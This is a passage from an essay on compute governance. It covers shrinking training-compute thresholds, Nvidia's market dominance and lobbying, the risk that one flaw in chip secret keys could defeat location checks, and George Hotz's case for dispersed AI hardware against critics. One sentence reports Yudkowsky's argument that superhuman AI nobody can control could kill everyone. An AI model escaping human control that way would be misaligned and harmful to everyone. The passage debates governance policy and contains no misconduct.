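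Better algorithms will also reduce the protection that scale provides. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. If that continued for five years, a result that now takes 10^25 FLOP would take about 181 times less, and a single petaflop machine could match it in under two years instead of 317. The largest developers would be using more computing power by then, so a fixed threshold would still identify their models. But models trained with less computing power than the threshold could be as dangerous as the ones it was written for.

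Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from these controls. That protects ordinary users' privacy and saves regulators from monitoring millions of machines. But it also means compute governance can't deal with every dangerous use of AI, because some specialised models, such as those for military or biological work, may need far less computing power than a general-purpose one.

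One control they discuss, a physical limit on the speed of the links between chips, fits this division well. It would leave a single machine as useful as before but make it harder to combine 10,000 of them. Hotz's ten gaming cards are already close to this, since their links are much slower than those of Nvidia's data-centre chips.

### Relying on a dominant supplier

A government can act quickly through a company that supplies most of the market. Nvidia told customers that it wouldn't sell to anyone who rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. BIS similarly interprets an older rule as covering data centres where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. Nvidia can apply such a condition worldwide through its contracts. If there were 50 chip suppliers, some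 would probably look for ways around it.

But a customer that loses its supply this way may have no chance to appeal. Sastry and colleagues want controls on computing power to come with procedural safeguards, which a government can write into law. A company's sales policy needn't include any, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether it refused a customer for security or commercial reasons. More suppliers would protect customers from unfair refusals, but they would also protect customers with bad intentions.

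A dominant company can also oppose rules that threaten its sales. In 2025, Nvidia led a successful campaign, with White House support, to remove the Gain AI Act from that year's defence bill. The Act would have given American companies the chance to buy advanced chips before exporters could send them to China. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. Splitting Nvidia's business among several companies wouldn't necessarily end such lobbying, because they could campaign together through a trade association. But some of them might sell little to China and have no reason to join in.

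Nvidia's political position is weaker in late 2026. All three bills in the defence package survived negotiations even though they would restrict Nvidia or its suppliers, and the company has said it is open to limits on exports to American adversaries. Its influence therefore hasn't stopped regulation permanently, though it may have delayed some of it by a year.

Nvidia's closeness to the government creates a different problem. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump lobbied Nvidia's board before it reinstated Huang in November 2026. Trump's administration also decides which chips Nvidia may export. When one company matters this much, a president has more reason to intervene in its management, and officials may find it harder to enforce the rules against it.

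Relying on one design also means that a single flaw can affect most of the world's AI chips. If researchers found a way to copy the secret keys in Nvidia's chips, location checks could fail on more than 60% of new computing power at once. With several independent designs, the same discovery would affect a smaller share, but regulators would have more designs to check for flaws. Two or three large designers would probably be easier to regulate than one or 50, because a rule could reach nearly all chips through a few companies, and no single company's refusal or failure would determine whether the rule worked.

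### Hotz's case for dispersed ownership

Hotz would see much of this as support for his side, because he set out to remove the bottleneck that helps regulators. In public debates in 2023, he argued that powerful AI was most dangerous when only a few people had it, and that if many people owned capable machines, they could use their own AI to defend themselves against criminals, companies or governments.

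The strength of this case is that it doesn't depend on the good intentions of whoever controls the bottleneck. A government could use the same licence system to stop a dangerous training run or to cut off its political opponents. Sastry and colleagues are much more favourable to regulation, but they also list centralisation of power among its risks.

Some critics think that spreading powerful AI would multiply the danger. Suppose each owner has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a disaster that nobody else can stop. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then about 1% with 10 independent owners and about 63% with 1,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, raised a different objection in a 2023 debate with Hotz. He said that giving more people their own superhuman AI doesn't protect them if nobody can control it.

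The calculation assumes an attack that nobody else can stop. If defenders with similar machines could block most attacks, Hotz's argument would be much stronger, because more owners would mean more defenders. Defence may work well against fraud or hacking, where people can repair software and restore data. It is harder against an engineered disease, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and vaccines take time to make and distribute. The best policy may therefore vary with the danger, which is why Sastry and colleagues would reserve controls on computing power for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs.

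Hotz's plan also has a practical weakness. People who own single petaflop machines can run and adapt powerful models, but they can't train one from scratch in a useful time. Cheap hardware would give them privacy and protection from having their access cut off, but they would still depend on the few large companies or governments with tens of thousands of linked chips to train and publish good models.
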